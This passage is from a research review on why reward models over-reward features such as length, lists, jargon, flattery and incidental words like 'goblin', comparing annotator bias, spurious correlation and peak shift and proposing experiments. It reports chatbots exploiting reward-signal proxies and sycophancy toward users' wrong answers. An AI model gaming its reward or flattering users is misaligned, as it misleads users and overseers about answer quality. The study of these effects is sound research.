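They first used four public reward models, which scored matched answers higher without the word "AI", to pick the best of up to 16 answers from the policy. The word still became more common. They then used a reward model trained on the distorted pairs to train two ordinary language models whose better answers were no more likely to contain the word. The share of answers containing it rose from 10 to 21 percent in one model and from 11 to 15 percent in the other. These increases are much smaller than the original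 policy's, which suggests that most of the original increase came from that policy's tendency to use the word in its better answers. A chatbot can therefore come to exaggerate a feature that the reward model doesn't favour.

The effect depended on how strongly the word correlated with quality. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the share containing "AI" from 11 to 33 percent when such answers were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when they were no better. Mixing just 5 percent of the distorted pairs into ordinary human-labelled data had about as much effect as using the full set.

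Hahm and colleagues built the correlation in deliberately and leave open whether one this strong arises in ordinary training. Length is more likely than most features to correlate this strongly with preference, because a better answer often does need more words. Their measure also records only whether "AI" appears, not how often, so it can't show whether an answer that repeated the word more than any training answer would have scored even higher.

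### The goblins

Something similar seems to have happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in the chatbot's answers after the release of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. Both words appeared in metaphors. The company traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all answers but contained 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

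OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without these words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited, but OpenAI didn't report how much higher. Mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the signal applied only to answers with them. Later models then learned from text that earlier ones had written, including the mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did.

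The developers wanted playfulness, and goblins happened to accompany it. Peak shift requires a feature that varies along a scale, such as wavelength in Hanson's pigeon experiment, where 540 nanometres lay beyond the rewarded 550. A metaphor either contains a goblin or doesn't, so learners can apparently overvalue an incidental feature in a way that peak shift can't explain. Whatever produced the goblins could also produce a preference for length, even though length varies along a scale.

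One could reply that goblins are a feature of very playful writing. OpenAI found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls and pigeons, which would fit this explanation. To settle the question, someone would have to score equally playful answers with and without creatures, because the answers OpenAI compared shared a task but may have differed in playfulness.

Annotator bias is also possible. OpenAI does not describe how it built the reward signal, and people may have liked the goblins at first. OpenAI itself calls a single goblin harmless and even charming. The case is good evidence that a reward signal can favour an irrelevant word, but weaker evidence about the cause.

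### Removing a bias or moving it

If a reward model relies on a stand-in for quality, such as length, an obvious remedy is to stop rewarding the stand-in. Lamparth and colleagues used a length penalty, which left their chatbot overconfident. The strongest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, but on open trivia questions it fell from 56 to 41 percent, while the probability that the chatbot gave for its answers being right rose from 80 to 84 percent. These stated probabilities also became a worse guide to which answers were correct.

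Their explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not certain, but". Reward models often score confident answers higher anyway, so the policy gains reward in two ways by sounding sure. This is plausible, but they did not test directly whether confidence had more influence on the reward after the penalty. The rise in stated confidence is also small compared with the fall in accuracy, so the penalty may have damaged the open answers in some other way. The size of the fall is uncertain too. With four training runs per setting, the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower accuracy is 29 to 52 percent.

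Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot show whether a correction like this removed a bias or moved it. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and real quality, each measured in standard deviations, and the correction drops length from the sum. The three features are unrelated on the test set. Any benchmark computed on that set depends only on its answers and the two scoring formulas, with and without length, so the result is the same whichever chatbot the developers later train.

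The effect of training, however, depends on how the features correlate in that chatbot's own answers. As with annotator bias, training shifts each feature in proportion to its covariance with the score. With the penalty strength β at 1, dropping length from the score changes average confidence and quality by minus their respective correlations with length. Four chatbots could respond to the same correction as follows.

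| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias moved to confidence |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Useful length removed |

The benchmark result is identical in all four rows, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every test answer. (In the original proof, the correlation with confidence is positive in the middle two cases, so confidence falls instead of rising, but the argument is the same.)

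The proof does not cover tests on what chatbots write after training. Lamparth and colleagues show that developers can distinguish the outcomes by training with and without the correction and comparing answer quality and the features they did not target. None of the 30 published works the researchers surveyed reported all of this evidence.

They also tested a published length correction on five reward models. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But choosing the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the models, this correlation changed sign, so longer answers now tended to score lower. Zhang and colleagues noticed a similar trade-off in a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained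 to remove several biases. Its win rate for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 percent, but its win rate for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent.

Such trades are unsurprising if the cause is spurious correlation, because several features can accompany good answers at once. But they are not evidence against peak shift, since a learner that overshot in both length and confidence could also become more confident if a penalty kept its answers short.

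### Longer answers than the data contain

Spurious correlation explains why a reward model might give points for length, but it doesn't determine the score of an answer longer than any in the training data. Suppose a question has only ten relevant facts, at 40 words each, and no training answer is longer than 400 words. The rater who values completeness gains nothing from a longer answer. A reward model might stop adding points at 400 words, or it might keep adding 0.02 points per word and score a 2,000-word answer 32 points above a 400-word one. Either way, it would be relying on the same spurious correlation.

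The main weakness of the spurious correlation explanation is that it fits too many possible results. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a reward model's scores levelled off beyond roughly 100 tokens. The explanation is compatible with that result, but it would also be compatible with scores that rose steadily or peaked and then fell, depending on how the network extrapolates.

Little of the evidence for spurious correlation comes from testing reward models outside their training range. Mentions of "AI" and goblins have no training range in the relevant sense, and the formatting tests compare answers with and without a feature. Singhal and colleagues did train policies to write much longer answers. But the answers in the WebGPT preference data averaged 169 tokens, so the trained policy's average of 230 was probably still within the range of lengths in the reward model's training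 data.

Spurious correlation and peak shift can therefore both be true. A correlation in the data could lead the reward model to use length in place of completeness, and the contrast between chosen and rejected answers could then lead it to score answers highest when they are longer than the chosen ones. Peak shift alone would not explain why the model uses length, since chosen and rejected answers also differ in other features, including completeness.

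## What each explanation predicts and how to test it

It is natural to treat annotator bias, spurious correlation and peak shift as rivals. The argument for doing so has three premises.

1. Some reward models score exaggerated answers higher than the designers think they deserve.
2. This excess has a single cause.
3. Annotator bias, spurious correlation and peak shift are different causes.

If all of these are true, evidence for one explanation counts against the other two.

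Reward models' preference for longer answers probably has no single cause, because there are at least three things to explain: why longer answers win more often in the labels, which property of an answer the model uses to predict those wins, and how it scores answers longer than any in the data. Annotator bias explains only the labels. Spurious correlation explains both the labels and the model's use of length in place of facts. Peak shift concerns only answers longer than the chosen ones.

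Most combinations of these explanations are therefore consistent. If annotators like long answers, length will predict their labels, and a reward model trained on those labels could then favour answers even longer than the annotators like. A spurious correlation could have the same result. Annotator bias and spurious correlation can also act together, since people may like length a little for itself while longer answers also contain more facts. Peak shift can also occur without either. If people have good reason to prefer 200 words to 150, and the designers agree, then the labels are sound and the model is right to use length, but it could still give its highest score to 230 words. Peak shift does require the chosen and rejected answers to differ in length.

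The explanations still conflict over how much each contributes. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-word answer 1.0 point above a 200-word one with the same facts, while the annotators' own choices between such answers imply a difference of 0.4. Annotator bias then accounts for 0.4 points, and only the other 0.6 are in dispute. Other accounts of extrapolation compete directly with peak shift, because they predict that the network's scores continue in a straight line or level off beyond the training data.

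### Six tests

The table shows what each explanation predicts when it acts alone, with length as the feature.

| Test | Annotator bias | Spurious correlation | Peak shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people to judge the exaggerated answers | They prefer them | They don't, if the facts are the same | They don't |
| Lengthen answers past the training range | No prediction there | No prediction there | Score peaks beyond the chosen answers, or keeps rising |
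| Keep the chosen answers, move the rejected ones closer | No change | No change, or less reliance on length | Peak moves further out |
| Add rejected answers that are too long | Score follows the new labels | Preference for length weakens | Peak returns to the chosen answers |
| Train on ratings of good answers alone | Preference remains | Remains if longer answers still get higher ratings | Overshoot disappears |
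| Balance the data by length | Preference weakens or disappears | Preference disappears | Overshoot disappears |

Asking people which answer they prefer is informative only if they resemble the original annotators and have about as much time. If they choose a 400-word answer over a 200-word one with the same facts, the reward model may have learned their taste. If they don't, the extra preference for length comes from the model, and both other explanations remain possible. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of comparisons, so taste is unlikely to explain everything. The facts need to be the same in both answers because people may prefer the longer one for its detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, which are naturally longer,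 and that users sometimes ask for them outright.

Scoring answers that are longer or more emphatic than any in the training data tests only peak shift, because the other two explanations don't predict what happens there. A score that keeps rising would fit peak shift only in the loose sense, since the strict sense requires the score to peak and then fall.

Even the strict prediction depends on the shape of the gradients, because Spence's subtraction needs gradients with a rounded top to produce a peak shift. *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022) reports that generalization in image-recognition networks tends to fall off in a straight line, whereas biological gradients follow an exponential or bell-shaped curve. If excitation falls in a straight line from 1 at 200 words to 0 at 300, and inhibition falls from 1 at 150 words to 0 at 250,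 the difference stays at 0.5 from 200 to 250 words and then shrinks. The score is flat where bell-shaped gradients would produce a peak, so a reward model could subtract as Spence supposed and still show no peak shift.

The most distinctive of the six tests is making the rejected answers closer in length to the chosen ones. For the learner that scores by similarity, replacing 150-word rejected answers with 175-word ones moves the peak from 227 words to 238. Neither of the other explanations predicts this. If people prefer longer answers, that preference doesn't depend on which alternatives they see, so with enough data the score should stay the same. If length is a proxy for facts, and each fact still takes 40 words, the score should stay about the same, or depend less on length if the smaller differences are harder to detect.

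The test also separates Spence's mechanism from correct statistical inference. The learner that scores by likelihood can also peak beyond the chosen answers, but its peak moves in the opposite direction from the one Spence's mechanism predicts. With the wider spread of 60 for the rejected answers, raising their average length from 150 to 175 words lowers the peak from 314 to 257 words.

A steeper rise alone would be weak evidence of peak shift, because the slope can double without it. Suppose the experimenter always labels the 200-word answer as chosen, and training separates the two answers' scores by one point. If the score rises in a straight line with length, it rises by 0.02 points per word when the rejected answer has 150 words, and by 0.04 when it has 175. Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by using a rater who is less consistent about closer pairs, and by looking at where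 the score peaks rather than how high it gets.

Every explanation predicts that adding rejected answers that are too long will reduce the preference for length, so this test alone does little to distinguish them. If annotators reject 300-word answers, the model can learn from the labels that annotators dislike answers of that length. Longer answers also win less often, which weakens any spurious correlation with length. On Spence's account, inhibition from the rejected answers on each side pushes the peak in opposite directions. Experiments with people have the same ambiguity. Alcalá and colleagues placed an S− on each side of the S+ partly so that participants could not rely on a rule such as "the greener, the more likely". If the peak returns to the chosen answers, two shifts may have cancelled out, or "longer is better" may just no longer fit the data.

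Training a reward model only on ratings of good answers removes the S−, provided the ratings are nearly equal. Otherwise, the lowest-rated answers could act as an S−. Work on robots and game-playing programs gives some reason to expect less overshoot with this training. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) uses ranked examples to do better than the best of them, and proves that expert examples alone may reveal little about the underlying reward. If the model still gave higher scores to answers longer or more emphatic than those it was trained on, contrast could not be the cause.

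A test should not compare ratings from one group of judges with pairwise choices from another. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added distracting features to answers and found that language models acting as judges reversed about 35 percent of their pairwise preferences, but only 9 percent of their preferences when they scored each answer separately. A reward model trained on ratings might therefore favour length less because the judges did. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released pairwise choices for answers that already had ratings, so the two kinds of judgement can be compared on the same answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used this data and found that models trained on the ratings did much better on benchmarks than models trained on the pairs. That comparison included bad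 answers as well as good ones, and benchmark accuracy doesn't show where a score peaks. A better test would form the pairs directly from the ratings, so that both reward models learned from the same judgements.

### Why balancing settles so little

Balancing the data cannot distinguish peak shift from spurious correlation, because both require the feature to predict the label. If length no longer predicts which answer wins, using it as a proxy for quality does not help a reward model predict the label, and there is no consistent direction in which to overshoot. Balancing also largely removes from the data any preference the raters had for longer answers. The test can still help show whether the reward model's preference for length came from the preference pairs or from the underlying language model.

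It is also hard to balance data properly. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, define balance by asking how often someone could identify the chosen answer from one feature alone, guessing when the two answers tie. The feature is balanced if this accuracy is 50 percent. When all chosen answers come from one model and all rejected answers from another, they show that

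$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert,$$

where p_c and p_r are the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have the feature.

Suppose half of the prompts are about coding, and lists appear in 80 percent of the chosen answers to them and 20 percent of the rejected ones. The presence of a list then predicts whether an answer was chosen with 80 percent accuracy. Suppose the other prompts ask for advice and the shares are reversed. Lists now predict rejection, also with 80 percent accuracy. Over the whole dataset, lists are equally common in chosen and rejected answers, so the accuracy is 50 percent. A reward model can still learn to favour lists for coding and penalise them for advice.

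Discarding pairs can also create a new bias. Suppose longer answers win 60 percent of the time, but only because they contain more facts. To balance the data, researchers discard a random third of those wins. Among pairs where both answers contain the same number of facts, longer answers used to win half the time, and now they win 40 percent. A reward model that can count facts would learn to penalise length. This may partly explain why two of the correlations that Singhal and colleagues measured became slightly negative after balancing.

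Removing the biased pairs doesn't always eliminate the bias either. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model trained on data with a formatting bias favoured answers with bold text 89 percent of the time and answers with lists 92.5 percent of the time. Removing the biased pairs only partly reduced these preferences, and the model became noticeably less accurate on a general benchmark.

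### The nearest existing tests

No published study seems to have tested peak shift in reward models by name. The closest experiment is in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues asked whether a chatbot could improve by learning from pairs in which even the better answer was worse than its own. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The experiment used the number of sections with bold headings as a stand-in for quality. The researchers had a small Llama model write answers with an exact number of these sections, trained the same model on them, and counted the sections in its answers to new prompts.

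| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| Imitation of answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of answers with 9 | 24.6 |

After training on pairs that favoured three sections over two, the model put nearly every word of some answers in bold. The effect reversed direction when the chosen and rejected answers were swapped, as it did in the rats trained on loud and quiet noise. Pairs without a difference had almost no effect. This is good evidence that contrast can produce extreme exaggeration. Annotator bias cannot explain why the model went so far past three sections, since no label favoured more than three sections over fewer.

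The result fits peak shift only in the loose sense, because there is no evidence of a peak near three. Training on imitation of answers with nine sections also led to an average of 24.6 sections, so some exaggeration occurred without any rejected answers. Geng and colleagues chose the training settings by their results on held-out prompts. If they chose the settings that produced the most sections, 81.1 is closer to a maximum than to a typical result.

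They measured what a chatbot wrote, not how a reward model scored it. A chatbot writes one word at a time, so each bold heading may make another more likely, and a small preference for them could grow within a single answer. DPO does implicitly define a score, based on how much more probable training has made an answer. But *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows that these scores depend more on an answer's particular words and symbols than those of an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Bold markers are symbols of this kind, so an ordinary reward model might overshoot less.

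The same team also varied how much better the chosen answers were than the rejected ones. Using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, they found that larger quality differences improved benchmark performance up to a difference of about 0.55 on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. This is weak evidence against peak shift, which predicts more overshoot from closer pairs, because the chosen answers changed along with the rejected ones and a mathematics test doesn't measure overshoot.

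Pairs from two fixed models resemble an S+ and an S− most closely, but they are also the most likely to introduce spurious correlations. Curci and colleagues compared such pairs with a dataset drawn from many models. A small OLMo model gained 4.8 points on average across four benchmarks after training on the varied dataset, but lost 0.1 after training on pairs from two fixed models. They attribute the difference to consistent stylistic differences between the two fixed models. A test for peak shift that used two fixed models would have the same problem.

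Other recent work provides only parts of a test. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen answer contained 37 percent more hedging words. The correlation between hedging and the model's preferences on other pairs then rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen answers were also politer and 29 percent longer, so hedging may not have been the cause, and a correlation doesn't show where the score peaks. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained separate reward models on each. For models that output a single score, accuracy hardly depended on the training group, but equally accurate models can still score very long answers differently.

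Tests that only add or remove a feature cannot show how a reward model's score changes as the feature gets stronger. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, explains a reward model's preferences by behaviours that a small edit could switch on or off. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) used a graded test, though on chatbots rather than reward models. It varied how confidently a user stated an opposing opinion on a moral question. These opinions influenced nine chatbots, but in four of them the effect did not grow steadily with the user's confidence. In GPT-5 mini, it was largest at the middle level.

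### An experiment with a simulated rater

Testing for peak shift requires knowing how the rater would judge answers that never appear in the training data. The simplest way is to simulate the rater. The experiment that Lambert describes used a large reward model in place of human judges, but a formula is enough here. The simulated rater scores 200-word answers highest and deducts 0.02 points for every word above or below that length. It chooses between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, so a 200-word answer beats a 150-word or 250-word one 73 percent of the time.

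The experimenter would build three training sets of 10,000 pairs each. In the one-sided set, every pair has a 150-word answer and a 200-word answer, and the experimenter swaps the labels on a random quarter of the pairs. The two-sided set has 7,500 pairs of 150 and 200 words and 2,500 pairs of 200 and 250 words, with no labels swapped. In both sets, the answers in each pair differ by 50 words and the longer one wins 62 percent of the time. A reward model that could only score length linearly would therefore learn the same slope from both, about 0.0094 points per word. The close set matches the one-sided set, except that its shorter answers have 175 words.

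The experimenter would train several reward models on each set, then use them to score versions of new answers at many lengths from 50 to 1,000 words. Most of these lengths would be between 150 and 300 words, where a peak is likely. The peak-shift predictions below assume a similarity gradient 50 words wide.

| Explanation | One-sided set | Two-sided set | Close set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator bias | Rises to 200, no prediction beyond | Peaks at 200 | Rises to 200, no prediction beyond |
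| Spurious correlation | No peak if length acts as a straight line | The same line | Almost the same line |
| Peak shift | Peaks near 227 | Peaks between 200 and 215 | Peaks near 238 |

The rater never likes an answer more for exceeding 200 words, so annotator bias cannot explain higher scores beyond that length. Length is this rater's real criterion, so it isn't strictly spurious. In the spurious correlation row, the model has learned that longer answers usually win but not where this stops being true. If it extended that linear trend, a 1,000-word answer would score about 7.5 points above a 200-word one.

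Peak shift predicts a range of peaks for the two-sided set because the peak depends on how closely the model fits the labels. A strong penalty on the score function gives each pair about the same influence, so the three-to-one majority of pairs below 200 words leaves the peak near 215 words. A model that fits both kinds of pair well peaks at 200 words.

A different score curve in the two-sided set would not by itself establish peak shift, because a network could learn the rater's liking correctly where it has data and extrapolate in a straight line beyond it. Its score would then keep rising after one-sided training and fall after two-sided training, without any gradients of excitation and inhibition. The close set separates the two explanations better, because the slope of that line would hardly change there, whereas Spence's account predicts a peak further out. The direction in which the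 peak moves matters more than the exact figures of 227 and 238, which depend on the assumed width.

One confound is that only the two-sided set contains 250-word answers, so its reward models are trained on more long answers. Adding randomly labelled pairs of 250-word answers to every set would reduce this difference without teaching the models anything about length.

Reward models may also favour length before the experiment begins. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the reward model's preferences correlated with length at 0.34 before the further training. The experimenter should therefore score every answer both before and after training, and train a control group on the same pairs with entirely random labels.

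The hardest problem is making a 1,000-word answer that differs from a 200-word one only in length, because padding makes an answer repetitive and new material makes it more informative. *PrefPalette* (2025) partly solves this by having a large language model rewrite a text at several levels of one attribute while keeping its meaning. The experimenter could make one series of answers by padding and another by adding facts. If a peak appeared at the same length in both, it would be hard to attribute to repetition or extra information.

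## Exaggerated answers judged by people and by reward models

The most direct of the six tests is to show people the same exaggerated answers that a reward model has scored and ask which they prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features. Their reward models favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, but did not penalise jargon and vagueness, which people disliked. An explanation of how reward models score one feature may therefore not apply to another.

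### Rewriting an answer twice

The test needs counterfactual pairs. The obvious way to make one is to ask a language model to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, but language models also correct the spelling and tidy the grammar. A reward model may then respond to those changes instead of the length.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, get around this by rewriting twice. For a short answer, they have a language model lengthen it and then shorten the result again. They ignore the original and compare the two rewrites:

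$$\text{effect of length} = R(\text{lengthened}) - R(\text{lengthened, then shortened}),$$

where R is the reward model's score. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so the effect of the tidying should cancel. One of their examples is a scruffy online post about the history of first-person shooter games. ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave the original 0.117, the lengthened version 0.155 and the shortened-again version 0.147. Measured against the original, length seems to add 0.038. Measured against the second rewrite, it adds 0.007, so most of the apparent gain came from other changes.

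Averaged over many answers, this gives the true effect if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score separately from the feature under study. Reber and colleagues checked the method on film reviews by measuring the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. With a single rewrite, which also fixed the typos, an opening vowel appeared to lower the score, and more so as the number of typos grew. With two rewrites, the effect stayed near zero.

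When they then tested real reward models, length appeared to have a much larger effect if they compared the average scores of long and short answers than if they rewrote answers twice. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. The correlations of up to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found between length and score have the same weakness, because longer answers differ in other ways too. But rewriting twice measures only the step from a shorter version to a longer one, and a small average effect for that step doesn't rule out a large effect for far longer answers.

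The first assumption is also doubtful for length, since longer versions of an answer tend to contain more detail. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer answer about exercise specifies 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone, while the shorter one does neither.

### The pairs and the judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question, exaggerate one feature of the answer, and then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. They compared the exaggerated answer with the rewrite, using 100 pairs for each feature. For length, lists and jargon, they used one-sentence questions that people had put to chatbots on Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where vagueness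 is a clear fault.

Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. For four of the features, the judges were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, who had to justify each choice in writing and received a dollar for about four minutes' work. They probably read more carefully than many annotators do. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers, because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was about, so these are the least independent of the human results.

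The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a collection of preference pairs. The skew rate is how often people or a model favour the exaggerated version. People and a model can have the same skew rate but disagree on individual pairs, so the miscalibration rate measures how often the model disagrees with the human majority. For example, if people and a model each favoured the flattering version in half of the pairs, but in unrelated halves, their skew rates would match and they would still disagree on half of the pairs.

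### Results for each feature

| Feature | People favoured the exaggerated version | Reward models favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Probably under 25% | About 61% |

The human figure for vagueness is an estimate from the average gap between people and models, which was 20.5 points across the five features.

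**Lists.** The training data, the human judges and the reward models all favoured lists. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was structured as a list, that answer was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. A reward model that learned this preference from its labels would behave as these models did, so neither peak shift nor spurious correlation is needed to explain this. The models disagreed with the human judges on 13 to 15 percent of the pairs, which is not much lower than the 19 percent expected from two judges who each picked the list at random 89.5 percent of the time.

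**Flattery.** The reward models favoured flattery no more than people did, so there is no excess to explain. They still disagreed with people on 40.6 percent of the pairs, so they often differed on which flattering answers were better. The test was also mild, because GPT-4o had instructions not to be "over the top", and it did not measure agreement with false beliefs. Fein and colleagues tested that in five reward models by having the user suggest a wrong answer. Every model favoured agreeing with the user more than 24 percent of the time, and two did so about 60 percent of the time.

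Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three commercial chatbots to judge the pairs. The chatbots favoured the flattering version 75 to 85 percent of the time, far more often than people or reward models did.

People usually preferred the shorter version, and the reward models the longer one. With 89 usable pairs, the margin of error on the human figure is about 10 points, too small to account for the gap. The models' preference for length therefore does not reflect these judges' taste, which leaves spurious correlation and peak shift as possible explanations. Both require the chosen answers in the training data to be longer than the rejected ones. But Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer version. If the labels did not favour length overall,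 the models may have acquired the preference from another feature that accompanies length, from a subset of the prompts, or from the language models they were built on.

**Jargon.** The reward models picked the jargon-laden version slightly less than half the time, so they showed almost no preference, whereas people disliked it. This fits peak shift poorly, because peak shift predicts a preference for the exaggerated version. In the training sample, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4 percent of the time. This weak correlation could have kept the models from learning to penalise jargon. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, while two judges choosing independently at the same rates would disagree on 49 percent, so the models' choices were not useful for predicting people's choices on jargon.

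The gap appears to be largest for **vagueness**, but the paired answers may differ in more than vagueness. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is in ordinary prose, while the vague one is divided under eight labels, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". Reward models that favour lists nine times out of ten could prefer the vague answer for its layout. If many pairs were like this, part of the result is a preference for formatting, which would fit spurious correlation better than peak shift.

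Averaged across the five features, the correlation was +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, although both preferred lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices than of people's, but it matters more that the average correlations have opposite signs.

### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues call the training labels human preferences, but most of the labels came from another reward model. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the original collection, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used a slightly later version of it.

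| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 7,221 | 9% |
| A rule about refusals | 6,709 | 8% |

The last group is listed as human-labelled, and people may have judged whether each answer was a refusal. But the preferred answer was then set by a fixed rule, which favoured the refusal if the prompt was harmful and the helpful answer if it was not. For the largest group, a language model wrote five answers to each prompt and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

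This weakens the test as evidence against annotator bias. The reward models may have learned their labels accurately even where they disagree with the crowdworkers, because the labels mostly record ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM could have got those preferences from people, or through a spurious correlation or peak shift in its own training. Scoring the rewritten pairs with ArmoRM would help show where the exaggeration arose. If ArmoRM made the same choices as the four models, the exaggeration was already in the labels, but if it matched the crowdworkers' choices, the four models added it.

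The collection's subject matter could also plausibly explain the tolerance of jargon. Liu and colleagues deliberately favoured mathematics and programming, which make up about 46 percent of the pairs. Technical terms are often appropriate in those subjects, and a reward model trained on the pairs might also accept such terms in answers to everyday questions.

The more serious gap for peak shift is that Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure where the rewritten answers fell relative to the training range. The training answers averaged 527 tokens, so a lengthened reply to a one-sentence question could easily have been shorter than many of them. Lists and technical terms were also common in the training data. The study shows that reward models and people diverge, but they may do so entirely within the training range, where no extrapolation is involved.

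### Repairing the models with exaggerated rejected answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial training pairs that contradict an unwanted pattern. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer only. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs.

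Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 points for jargon, which accounted for nearly all of the improvement. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. Disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery and from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists, although these changes could also be due to chance.

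The slight worsening makes sense, because the models had not favoured either feature more than people did. In the new pairs, only the rejected answer has the added feature, so the repair teaches the models to penalise it even where people like it. Fein and colleagues had a related problem when they edited reward models to stop them agreeing with users' wrong answers, because the models then also agreed less with right ones.

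The repair seems to have taught the models a general penalty more than better judgement. Afterwards, they favoured the longer version about 45 percent of the time, down from 60. If their choices had been unrelated to people's both before and after the repair, this change alone would have reduced disagreement by about 5 points, slightly more than the actual reduction. For jargon, the same calculation gives 15 of the 17 points. The unchanged benchmark score is only weak evidence against side effects, because Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed test set can't show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it.

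Peak shift and spurious correlation both predict the success with jargon and vagueness, so that success does not identify the cause. The exaggerated rejected answers act as an S− (the unrewarded stimulus) with more of the feature than the chosen answers, and they also make the feature a less reliable sign of quality.

The two accounts predict different score changes for more extreme answers. If the new rejected answers have 400 words and the learner scores by similarity, their inhibition is strongest near 400 words and fades further out, so a 1,000-word answer would keep almost the same score. If the learner instead adds a fixed number of points per word, the repair lowers that number, and a 1,000-word answer would lose more points than a shorter one. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared only two versions of each answer, so we can't tell from their data which pattern holds.

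### More recent comparisons

In the 1,000 pairs of ordinary chatbot replies in the *BiasReducer* test set, people had chosen the shorter answer. Five reward models made the same choice 33 percent of the time on average, with a range of 20 to 51 percent. One of the five, which Bharadwaj and colleagues had also tested, chose the shorter answer 36 percent of the time.

These figures come from a set that leaves out every pair in which the person chose the longer answer. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 57 percent of the time, and a reward model has learned nothing else about their choices. The model would do best across all votes by always picking the longer answer, but it would then get every pair in this set wrong. The results show that the models lean towards longer, more formatted answers. Showing that they lean further than people do would also require their accuracy on pairs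 where the person chose the longer answer.

A training experiment in the same work suggests that the extra words added little quality. Training a small chatbot against one of these reward models lengthened its average answer from 274 to 331 words but raised its quality rating, given by Claude Sonnet 5 on a ten-point scale, only from 4.24 to 4.29. After the team edited the reward model to rely less on superficial features, the same training produced answers averaging 285 words with a rating of 4.53. A second chatbot also gave shorter answers when trained against the edited reward model instead of the original, but their quality was the same.

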